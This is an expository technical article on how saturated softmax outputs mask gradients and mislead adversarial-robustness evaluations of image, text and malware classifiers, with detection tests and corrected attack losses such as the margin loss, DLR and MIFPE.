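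To avoid the problem, the researchers replaced the cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between the two logits. They ran the same attack, an automatically tuned version of PGD, with each loss. The table gives the robust accuracy of the three convolutional models in percent. "Clear" and "swatches" refer to the training set.

| Model | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Logit loss, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Logit loss, 255/255 |
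|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, swatches | 30.4 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Small network, clear | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Small network, swatches | 82.5 | 82.4 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16, clear | 13.4 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, swatches | 100 | 100 | 45.3 | 0 |

At a budget of 255/255, the true robust accuracy is zero in every row, but only the logit loss brings the measured value to zero in all of them. With the cross-entropy loss, the ResNet-20 trained on swatches even looks more robust as the budget grows, with its measured accuracy rising from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255.

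At 8/255, the largest budget at which the researchers considered the changes invisible on a screen, the choice of loss made a real difference to only one of these six models. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had the worst gradients of all, but its accuracy at this budget stayed at 100% under the logit loss. It fell only to 99.5% at 16/255 and 92.1% at 32/255. Masked gradients invalidated the original evidence for its robustness, but the conclusion seems to have been right at small budgets.

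Other models support this reading. A linear classifier trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy up to a budget of 32/255 with either loss. The best ℓ∞ attack on a linear model is known exactly, so gradient attacks can't fall far short of it. A filled bubble differs from an empty one in many pixels, and a simple model can separate the two by a wide margin. CaiT, one of the transformers, also kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 on both training sets.

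This robustness came with lower accuracy. The models trained only on clear bubbles had accuracies below 80% on a test set that included swatches, so they would misread many unclear marks on real ballots. Training on swatches raised the accuracy of the transformer models and the ResNet-20 on this test set above 90%, but the ResNet-20 then lost all its robustness, even at 4/255. VGG-16, by contrast, became much more robust at 8/255 when trained on swatches.

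*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes this as the first observation of such masking in undefended classifiers, as far as its authors know. The ordinary text classifiers that Raina and colleagues trained with rescaled gradients are arguably an earlier example, since they were also undefended. In both cases saturation arose from normal training choices, so an evaluator can't rule it out just because the model's developers didn't try to mask gradients.

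### Which attacks actually failed?

The text classifiers are the only case in which score-based attacks were tested and failed. In the other cases, white-box attacks failed, and whether an attacker who can only send queries would also fail depends on the scores the model would return.

| Case | Attacks that failed | Scores available to a query attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | white-box | smaller probabilities mostly zero in 32-bit arithmetic at T = 100 |
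| Saturated sigmoid units | white-box | not reported |
| Error-correcting ensemble | white-box | not reported |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | white-box | one and zeros in 32-bit arithmetic, inferred from typical logits |
| Overconfident text classifiers | score-based | average top probability of 0.9998 |
| Ballot readers | white-box | [1.0, 0.0] for many images |

It is fairly safe to infer that score-based attacks fail on the ResNet-20 that reads ballots, because it returns the same two numbers for a whole class of images. An attack that starts from one of these images and reads the probabilities should find no difference between nearby probes. The same applies to typical images under the Max-Mahalanobis loss. The inference would be wrong for swatch B, because an attacker who receives 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at full precision can take its logarithm and recover the margin.

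The evidence from text also doesn't predict how large the error would be for images. A text attack searches a fairly short list of word edits, so it can still succeed by luck when it ranks them badly. That may be why the attacks on the overconfident film-review model still fooled it on many reviews. An image attack has to coordinate thousands of small pixel changes, so it might suffer more from saturation. However, saturation doesn't weaken Square Attack's initial stripes. The figures of 54% to 66% for the stronger text attacks do show that saturation can seriously mislead a score-based evaluation.

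## How can an evaluator detect the masking?

When an attack fails, the robust accuracy doesn't show whether the model resisted the attack or merely hid the search direction. An evaluator can start by looking at the model's outputs, which takes minutes, and then change how the model represents them. Comparisons between attacks and budgets come last, because they take the longest and their results have the most possible explanations.

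### Inspect the outputs

An evaluator with access to the logits can make four measurements on a few hundred correctly classified inputs.

| What to measure | Suspicious result | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of top probabilities and margins | many margins above 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or above 9.9 if the service prints four decimals | an easy task, on which a model can be both saturated and robust |
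| Share of probabilities equal to exactly 0 or 1 | more than a few percent | an interface that rounds ordinary outputs |
| Share of inputs whose gradient is exactly zero | anything above zero | a step without a useful derivative, or saturated units inside the network |
| Share of score queries that return the same scores as the starting image | most of them | changes too small to survive the rounding of pixel values |

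In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated the gradient check as one of six indicators that an attack has gone wrong. The check takes ten inputs and reports a failure if the gradient is zero or can't be computed for at least one of them. It flagged a distilled digit classifier that they had rebuilt to test it.

At margins between about 17 and 87, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can leave a gradient that is nonzero but wrong, which is harder to spot than a zero gradient. The evaluator can detect this error by adding up the components of the gradient with respect to the logits, because the exact components sum to zero. With two classes and a margin of 18, the exact components are −1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If rounding has removed the correct class's component, the sum is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, as large as the remaining component.

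Pintor and colleagues designed their indicators for gradient attacks. The closest equivalent for a score-based attack is to log the first few hundred replies for each image and count how many match the reply for the starting image. If most of them do, the evaluator should check the logits for the same queries. If the logits differ, the softmax or the rounding of its output is hiding the effect of the queries. If the logits are identical too, the information was lost before the logits were computed, for instance because the model rounds its inputs.

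High average confidence is weak evidence of masking by itself. Of the 19 robust models that Schwinn and colleagues compared, the two most confident both had an average confidence of 0.948, but only one had unusually large logits. Replacing the cross-entropy with the logit margin as the attack's loss cut that model's accuracy from 19.1% to 0.1%, while the other's went from 50.1% to 51.1%.

### Change the numbers but not the labels

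The most specific test for saturation changes the scores that the attack uses without changing any label. The evaluator repeats the same attack, with the same budget and random draws, at several temperatures, then in 64-bit arithmetic, and then on logits instead of probabilities. In exact arithmetic, all these versions of the model have the same adversarial examples, so each run gives an upper bound on the same true robust accuracy. If the bound falls from 54% to 18%, as it did for the overconfident film-review classifier under Textfooler, the original attack missed adversarial examples for at least 36% of the reviews.

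This test uses the same attack throughout. Other tests compare different attacks or budgets, so a gap between their results can also mean that one attack is better designed or tuned. Masking from random noise or a non-differentiable operation tends to persist when the scale changes, so a large fall after rescaling suggests that the output layer is the cause.

Tramèr and colleagues treated the result this way when they divided the logits of the Max-Mahalanobis defence by a constant. They found it worrying that the attack improved at all. Raina and colleagues urge evaluators of language classifiers to make temperature scaling a routine check, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes a logit-scaling attack among its checks for masking.

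With two classes, PGD would follow the same path at every temperature if arithmetic were exact, and Square Attack would accept the same candidates, so any improvement from changing the temperature must come from rounding. With more classes, temperature also changes how much weight the cross-entropy gives to each wrong class. A fall in accuracy still proves that the earlier attack missed adversarial examples, but the cause may be a poor objective rather than rounding.

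The evaluator should test a wide range of temperatures. A temperature of 30 reduces a logit margin of 98 to about 3, where the scores respond clearly to small changes. Much higher temperatures make all the probabilities nearly equal and obscure the margin again, so the accuracy measured under a score-based attack may fall and then rise as the temperature increases. The lowest measured accuracy is the best estimate, because every run gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy.

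Some models need the opposite correction. One of the 19 models had logits so close to zero that its confidence never reached 0.51. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled its logits to a fixed range before computing the cross-entropy, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 52.3% to 18.3%.

Switching to 64-bit arithmetic changes only the rounding, so it can show whether an attack failed because of lost digits or because of a poor objective. The conversion has to happen before the softmax, since a probability that has already rounded to 1 stays 1 in any format. However, 64-bit arithmetic only raises the margin at which this rounding occurs. At a margin of 200, the top probability still rounds to 1, and the correct class still drops out of the gradient. An unchanged result therefore doesn't rule out masking, and the evaluator should examine the logits next.

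Pintor and colleagues' results show how specific the switch to logits is as a test for the masking. They attacked several defences with an automatically tuned PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a loss that divides the logit margin by another gap between logits, so that the scale of the logits doesn't affect it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, on 100 inputs per defence.

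| Defence | Main obstacle to the original attack | Cross-entropy | Scale-free logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | saturated softmax | 99 | 0 |
| Layers that keep only their largest outputs | very noisy loss | 35 | 28 |
| Random transformations of the image | random gradients | 12 | 12 |
| Detector that measures local changes in the decision | very small gradients | 3 | 68 |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | very small gradients | 2 | 20 |

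Only the saturated model's accuracy under attack fell sharply when the loss changed. The logit loss did worse against the two defences that reject suspicious inputs. In the last row, the model's scores were often nearly equal, so the loss divided by a number close to zero and became unstable. If accuracy under attack rises after the switch, the new attack is therefore weak, and the lower figure is still the valid bound.

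Logits don't reveal saturation in a network's hidden units, so the evaluator would have to inspect those units directly. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply to a critique of the CLEVER robustness score, says that CLEVER avoids saturated sigmoids because it always uses logits, but this is true only of a sigmoid at the output.

The evaluator should run the attack's final images through the original model, whatever representation the attack uses, because a change in precision can change the labels of images very close to the decision boundary, and separate sigmoid outputs can tie.

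### Remove the limit on the change

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to a budget that allows any change to the image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attack can turn every image the same grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can be right at most 10% of the time. At a budget of 1, accuracy should be zero. The curve should also never rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

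The ballot-reading ResNet-20 and the error-correcting ensemble both broke these rules. The ResNet-20's measured accuracy rose with the budget, and the ensemble still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The ensemble's accuracy dropped quickly as the budget grew, which Verma and Swami had taken as evidence that the defence did not rely on masking. Tramèr and colleagues answered that accuracy fell but never reached zero, and called the figure at 0.5 a tell-tale sign of masking.

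An attack can also fail this test because it takes too few steps. One ensemble defence had been tested with ten PGD steps of 0.003, which can move a pixel by at most 0.03 however large the budget is. When Pintor and colleagues reran this attack with an unlimited budget, it failed on three of ten images. With 100 steps, robust accuracy at the normal budget fell from 48% to zero, so the loss had been usable.

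Pintor and colleagues also ran the unlimited attack on six published robust models, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. Schwinn and colleagues' results suggest that the error is often small. They had attacked models from four of the same six papers, and the best of their four losses lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the cross-entropy did. A failed unlimited attack proves that the optimiser can get stuck, but it doesn't measure how often this matters at a budget of 8/255.

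Saturated models can pass the test by luck. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and when the budget is unlimited, that point is an image of pure noise. The classifier may already misclassify this image, so the attack succeeds without using the gradient.

An evaluator can also plot the loss against the perturbation budget. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* shows the cross-entropy after a one-step attack growing linearly with the budget, and takes this as a sign that the gradient is informative. A flat start is harder to interpret, because the cross-entropy of any confident model stays near zero until the margin is small. Plotting the margin on the same axis resolves this. If the margin falls steadily while the loss stays at exactly zero, the attack is making progress, but the saturated softmax keeps it from showing in the loss.

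### Compare attacks that read different outputs

A white-box attack should beat a score-based one, and a score-based attack should usually do at least as well as a label-only one. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) gives an idea of the normal gap between white-box and score-based attacks. PGD reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks to 42%, 53% and 52%, while a version of PGD that estimated the gradient from scores reduced it to 53%, 62% and 65%.

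When a weaker attack outperforms a stronger one, Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the individual images on which the weaker attack succeeded and the stronger one failed. A few such images are normal. Label-only attacks in particular differ so much in quality that a small reversal is weak evidence of masking. A label-only attack that does worse may just have run out of queries, since Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000.

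To check whether saturation explains why a label-only attack outperforms a score-based one, the evaluator can run a score-based attack on the probabilities, the same attack on the logits, and a label-only attack, all on the same images. If the model is saturated, its accuracy should be high under the first attack and lower under the other two. If the attack on the logits also fails while the label-only attack succeeds, the obstacle is probably inside the network or in the score-based attack itself.

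Automatic warnings detect only some cases of this masking. According to Pintor and colleagues, the public leaderboard RobustBench flags an evaluation when Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks. If the submitted model outputs saturated probabilities, Square Attack may stall along with some of the gradient attacks, and the evaluation would not be flagged.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a large difference between reasonable one-step attacks as an additional sign of masking. Saturation should produce such a difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. The untargeted attack raises −log p_y, whose gradient vanishes as p_y approaches 1. A targeted attack lowers −log p_t for some wrong class t. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is close to 1 for the correct class and −1 for class t, so it stays large even as p_y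 approaches 1. The code must compute this loss from the logits, because −log p_t is infinite if p_t underflows to zero.

### Tests that a stalled attack passes

Several standard checks test for noise or unfinished optimisation, so they miss a perfectly flat loss. One of Pintor and colleagues' indicators samples 100 points very close to the input and flags a problem if the loss varies by more than 10% on average. Another flags a problem if the last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement. On the distilled network both measured exactly zero, the best possible result, even though the original attack left robust accuracy at 95% and using the logits reduced it to 1%. Both formulas divide by zero when the loss is exactly zero throughout, so reimplementations should treat that case as a warning.

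The usual test of convergence can also miss the masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often, but an attack that never makes progress passes this test. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the expectation that more steps should increase success. Both expectations can hold for a working attack, because its success rate rises before it levels off. The evaluator can check for this rise by plotting success against the number of steps from the start, since a stalled attack's curve is flat throughout.

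### Masked models that show no saturation

A model that masks its gradients in another way can pass all the output checks. Boytsov and colleagues put a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The combined network is differentiable everywhere. They traced its gradients and found no invalid values and no unusual share of tiny ones. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of one such model on CIFAR-10 and of an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for every query. The last row shows an attack that ignores the front end when it computes the gradient.

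| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 |
| PGD | 88 | 89 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 74 |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | 0 | 3 |

On the single model, an evaluator can detect the masking by comparing attacks, because Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails. This difference almost disappears on the ensemble, where randomness stops Square Attack even without the front ends. On an ensemble with no front ends, Square Attack left accuracy at 76%, while PGD reduced it to 2%.

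When Boytsov and colleagues built the ensemble from classifiers with mild adversarial training, its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined. An adaptive attack, which created adversarial examples using the classifier without its front end, reduced accuracy to 18.2%. Accuracy for the front-end models also stayed above zero at a budget of 1, so the budget curve would still have indicated masking. To detect the randomness, the evaluator can submit the same image several times and check whether the scores change.

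Even a full set of general signs can miss masking. Many designers test their defences for five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, and rule out masking if they see none. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights. The defence showed none of the five signs in its designers' own tests. Under PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 51% to 61% on images from 100 ImageNet classes. When PGD used gradients averaged over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 45%, lower than without the defence. Carlini and colleagues say the items on their own, much longer checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient.

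### When several attacks agree

Evaluators sometimes infer real robustness from similar results under very different attacks. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, tested a detector for Windows malware that rounds its input features more coarsely when it is uncertain. Standard gradient attacks succeeded on 31% to 37% of samples. Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% with at most 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJump on 18.7% with at most 3,000. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that this consistency "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

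Within these caps, the two black-box attacks did no better than the gradient attacks, so one possible sign of masking is absent. But the same feature of a defence can weaken every attack in the list. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi point out that the rounding creates regions where small changes to the input have no effect, which would leave a small probe with no change to measure. The detector also averages ten randomised passes through the network, and randomness is known to weaken both black-box attacks.

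Their adaptive attack gives another reason for doubt. It should have been the strongest, because it treats the rounding step as if it had a derivative and averages over the randomness, but it succeeded on 31.5% of samples, compared with 37.2% for the best standard attack. Its limit of 50 queries may have stopped it too early. Carlini and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

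Attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different samples. If one attack succeeds on 37.2% of samples and another on 24.3%, the share on which at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 37.2% to 61.5%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a sample as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Saturation is not the most likely problem here. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report a calibration error of 0.023. If the figure has its usual meaning, the detector's average confidence is within 2.3 percentage points of its 91% accuracy, though its outputs on individual samples could still be saturated.

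The most useful missing experiment is a control that runs Square Attack and HopSkipJump against the undefended detector with the same query caps. The paper reports these two attacks only against the defended detector, although gradient attacks succeeded on 68% to 75% of samples against the undefended one. If Square Attack and HopSkipJump also reached only about 20% on the undefended detector, their low success would be due to the query caps and not the defence.

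## How should an evaluator correct for it?

The right correction depends on what the model's developers claim. If they claim white-box robustness, the attacker is assumed to have the weights and can compute the logits, so the evaluator may use the logits too and may remove any final layer that doesn't change the label. If the developers claim only that customers can't fool the model through its interface, the evaluator has to work with the interface's replies. An adversarial example found through the logits disproves a claim of white-box robustness, but it doesn't necessarily disprove a claim about query access.

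A softmax layer usually doesn't change the label a system returns, but it can if the system also uses the probabilities to decide whether to answer. Suppose a service returns a label only when its top probability is at least 0.9. A cat picture with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 1 for "fox" and −1 for "horse" has a top probability of 0.84, so the service returns no label. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises that probability to one, and the service returns "cat". An attack on such a service can still use the logits to search, but the evaluator must judge its success on the complete system.

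### The margin loss

The simplest repair is to replace the cross-entropy with the margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss:

L_margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the attacker tries to raise it above zero. Its gradient is ∇z_k − ∇z_y, where k is the wrong class with the largest logit. No probability multiplies either term, so the gradient doesn't vanish as the model becomes more confident.

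*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared seven objectives on an ordinary digit classifier, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. Using projected gradient descent, the logit version of this loss succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.41. The same formula computed on probabilities succeeded on 74% of images, with an average change of 15.06 where it worked. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but with a larger average change of 4.11 than the logit version.

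These attacks minimised the size of the change plus a constant times the objective, so the two terms had to stay in balance. Along a line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays flat and then climbs steeply. With one objective based on that probability, the constant had to be about a million on average before the attack would move away from the starting image. The constant was then far too large, so the size of the change had little influence on the rest of the search. PGD has no such constant, so it avoids this problem, but rounding still affects it.

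The margin loss also measures success correctly, because it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues recommend consistent losses, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent when there are more than two classes. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the label is right. If the correct class has 0.45 and one other has 0.55, the loss is lower, at 0.80, even though the label is now wrong. An attack that keeps the image with the highest cross-entropy could therefore discard an image that fools the model and keep one that doesn't.

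### The difference-of-logits ratio

The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. For ℓ∞ PGD this is a remote danger, because the attack uses only signs, and somebody would have to shrink the logits by dozens of orders of magnitude before the signs disappeared. Croce and Hein nevertheless removed the dependence with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss:

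DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both differences by that constant, which then cancels. The table gives the values for the cat picture.

| Loss | Logits (4, 2, 1, −1) | Logits (400, 200, 100, −100) |
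|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.176 | 0 as computed; 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ exactly |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.667 | −0.667 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy of the enlarged logits has a gradient of exactly zero for all four classes. PGD can still use the gradients of the other two losses to change the image.

The attack can raise the ratio by closing the gap between "cat" and "dog", but it can also do so by lowering "fox", which enlarges the denominator without bringing a wrong label any closer. At the original logits, a small decrease in "fox" raises the DLR loss twice as much as the same decrease in "cat". This drawback may matter little in practice. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein's automatically tuned PGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was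 up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

DLR doesn't work with fewer than three classes, because there is no third logit. Using the second logit in its place makes the ratio −1 for every correctly classified input, so its gradient is zero. An evaluator of the ballot readers or the film-review classifiers therefore needs the margin loss or one of the rescaled losses below.

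An attack can also try each wrong class separately. The targeted version of DLR replaces the largest wrong logit with that of a chosen class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / [z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2]

The targeted DLR attack needs at least four classes, but it often lowers the measured accuracy further. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the untargeted DLR attack left 48.4% accuracy and the targeted one left 35.9%. The untargeted attack had five random restarts and the targeted one tried nine classes, so part of the difference may come from more attempts. Still, an evaluator who only replaces the cross-entropy with a scale-free loss may greatly overestimate the model's robust accuracy.

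### Temperature and precision

An evaluator can keep using the cross-entropy loss by dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 model from a paper on controlling neural level sets. Without rescaling, almost every component of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and rescaling alone made the assessment much more accurate.

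With more than two classes, the temperature also affects how the attack's weight is spread among the wrong classes. For the cat picture with its original logits, the cross-entropy puts 71% of that weight on "dog". At a temperature of 100, the share falls to 34%, and the attack raises "dog", "fox" and "horse" about equally, though only "dog" is close. At a temperature of 0.1, the share is above 99.99%, but the margin becomes 20, so 32-bit rounding removes "cat" from the gradient. The best temperature is low enough to concentrate the weight on the nearest class but high enough to prevent this rounding.

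One fixed temperature rarely works for every input. A temperature of 30 works for both look-alike ballot marks, whose margins were 97.8 and 36.6, but no single temperature works for a test set with margins from 1 to 1,000. The evaluator can run the attack at several temperatures and keep the worst result for each input, or fit the temperature to each input.

Computing in 64 bits is less work, and only the loss needs the extra precision, but it fixes fewer cases. The correct class still drops out of the gradient when the margin exceeds 36.7, so this fix barely works for the ballot mark, whose margin is 36.6, and fails for the enlarged cat logits.

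A small change to the formula avoids this error. The probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of the cross-entropy equals

Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

This form never subtracts p_y from one, so the correct class stays in the gradient until the small probabilities themselves underflow. Yu and colleagues use the same rearrangement to analyze the error.

### Losses built to limit rounding error

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu fit the temperature to each input automatically. Their loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest and then computes the cross-entropy:

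MIFPE = CE( z / Δ ), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2)

The attack recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. After the division, the gap between the top two logits is always exactly one, so if the attack differentiated through Δ, the gradient of that gap would be zero, and the attack needs to change the gap. For the cat picture, the divided logits are (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5) and the loss is 0.515, whether or not the original logits are multiplied by 100. Unlike DLR, the method also works with two classes.

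Yu and colleagues replaced the implicit factor of one by a factor t, chosen to minimise their bound on the rounding error. While the input is still correctly classified, this means maximising

(t/Δ) · (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class after the logits have been multiplied by t/Δ. A small t gives a small first factor, and a large t saturates the softmax and shrinks the second. The resulting loss is called T-MIFPE. For the cat picture the best t is about 1.17, and with two classes it is always about 1.28. At t = 1 the product is less than 2% below its maximum for the cat picture and less than 4% below it with two classes, so T-MIFPE has little left to gain in such cases.

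Experiments by Yu and colleagues support this. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 combinations of model and threat. T-MIFPE never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with MIFPE, and it did slightly worse on the two ImageNet models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives figures from the RobustBench leaderboard, whose attacks used at least 4,900 iterations.

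| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

On the level-set model, whose gradients vanish, every logit-based loss removed most of the error, and the plain margin loss did best. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ comparison, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower under T-MIFPE than under cross-entropy. T-MIFPE's results were within 0.4 points of the leaderboard on all of these except the MMA model, where accuracy was more than 7 points above the leaderboard figure. On handwritten digits, it was up to 3.7 points above.

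Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the level-set model but doubtful for the others, which are adversarially trained and mostly have modest confidence. At a margin of 3, 32-bit rounding changes 1 − p_y by roughly one part in a million, which should change the sign of very few gradient components. Rescaling also changes how the cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, and this seems the more likely cause of a gain of two or three points. Running the ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic on the same models would distinguish the two explanations. The MIFPE loss is useful either way, but an evaluator shouldn't take a small gain from it as evidence that a model was saturated.

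### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune anything.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps. It begins with a step size of twice the budget, halves it when progress slows, and then resumes from the best image so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same algorithm on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
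- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and one other as flat, moves towards it, and repeats this for nine classes.
- Square Attack runs once with 5,000 queries.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of 49 deterministic models, 48 had lower accuracy under it than in their original papers, and 13 of them lost more than 10 percentage points.

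If the model returns logits, a saturated softmax affects only APGD-CE. Halving the step size doesn't help, because a zero gradient gives no direction. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the targeted DLR loss. FAB uses the gradient of a difference between logits, and rescaling them doesn't move the point where that difference is zero. Square Attack only compares logit margins, and rescaling doesn't change their order. The next table gives Croce and Hein's results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255.

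| Defence | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |

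In the first two rows, as expected, the cross-entropy attack does far worse than all the others. The Max-Mahalanobis result also helps answer a question that Tramèr and colleagues left open, whether an ordinary margin loss would have broken that defence. The untargeted DLR attack, which follows the logit margin without targeting each class in turn, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.49% without a loss built specifically for it.

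All of this assumes that the model passed to AutoAttack returns logits. If the evaluator leaves the softmax in, a fully saturated model returns (1, 0, 0, 0) for the cat picture and for everything near it. DLR is then −1 everywhere, FAB's gradient is zero, and all of Square Attack's candidates have the same loss. APGD-CE applies a second softmax to these outputs and computes a loss of 0.74, which looks normal, but its gradient is also zero because it passes through the first, saturated softmax. Leaving the softmax in can therefore stall all four attacks, at least until one of Square Attack's random perturbations happens to change the label.

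Boytsov and colleagues later reported that their front-end models resisted FAB as well as the PGD variants, although FAB's designers had considered it resilient to gradient masking. When the package detects a randomised model, it prints a warning that is easy to miss and suggests a special version of the suite. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it can fail when the model also masks its gradients.

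Even on ordinary models, AutoAttack doesn't find the lowest attainable accuracy. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes a method that learns promising starting points for each defence and stops early on images that look hard to attack. On nearly 50 models, it always reached lower accuracy than existing methods, with about a tenth of the iterations. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, start with the cross-entropy and then switch to another loss, which makes a low-compute untargeted attack almost as effective as the targeted one. On a saturated model, the cross-entropy phase would presumably achieve nothing unless the evaluator rescaled the logits first.

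### When the attacker can only send queries

An evaluator testing a claim about query access should attack a local copy of the model behind the same interface, with the same rounding and number of digits. A local copy makes long attacks affordable. At 40,000 queries per image, an attack on 1,000 images takes 40 million queries, and few people would send that many to a paid service.

The easiest correction is to use the log-odds, log p_y − log p_k, when the reply contains enough digits. If the service prints (0.99997, 0.00003), the log-odds lie between 10.3 and 10.6. A printed zero gives only a lower limit on the log-odds, so the attack code should treat such replies as ties.

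If most replies are ties, the evaluator should switch to a label-only attack and run it until its result stops improving. The best way to check this is to plot robust accuracy against queries per image, extending the curve until doubling the queries makes no visible difference. A flat stretch alone isn't enough, because some attacks, such as HopSkipJump, make no progress while they estimate a direction. The evaluator should also run at least two attacks of different design, since label-only attacks vary so much in quality.

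Some developers claim robustness only against a limited number of queries. The evaluator can then read the accuracy at that limit off the same curve, but should also report the accuracy at the end of the curve. A model with 90% accuracy after 500 queries and 10% after 50,000 takes many queries to attack, but its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

The third approach, transfer, needs no useful scores at all. The evaluator trains a similar model without the step that causes the saturation, for example at the normal temperature, attacks it with gradients, and submits the resulting images to the real model. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes this as a standard test for defences and strengthens it with a confidence parameter κ. For a target class t, the attack minimises

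max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

With κ = 0, the attack stops at the substitute model's decision boundary. A larger κ pushes the image further into the wrong class, so a model whose boundary lies elsewhere is more likely to misclassify it too. It also changes the image more, so the evaluator has to check every image against the perturbation budget. An image that fools the real model but exceeds the budget can still be the starting point for a label-only attack, and is probably a much better one than random noise.

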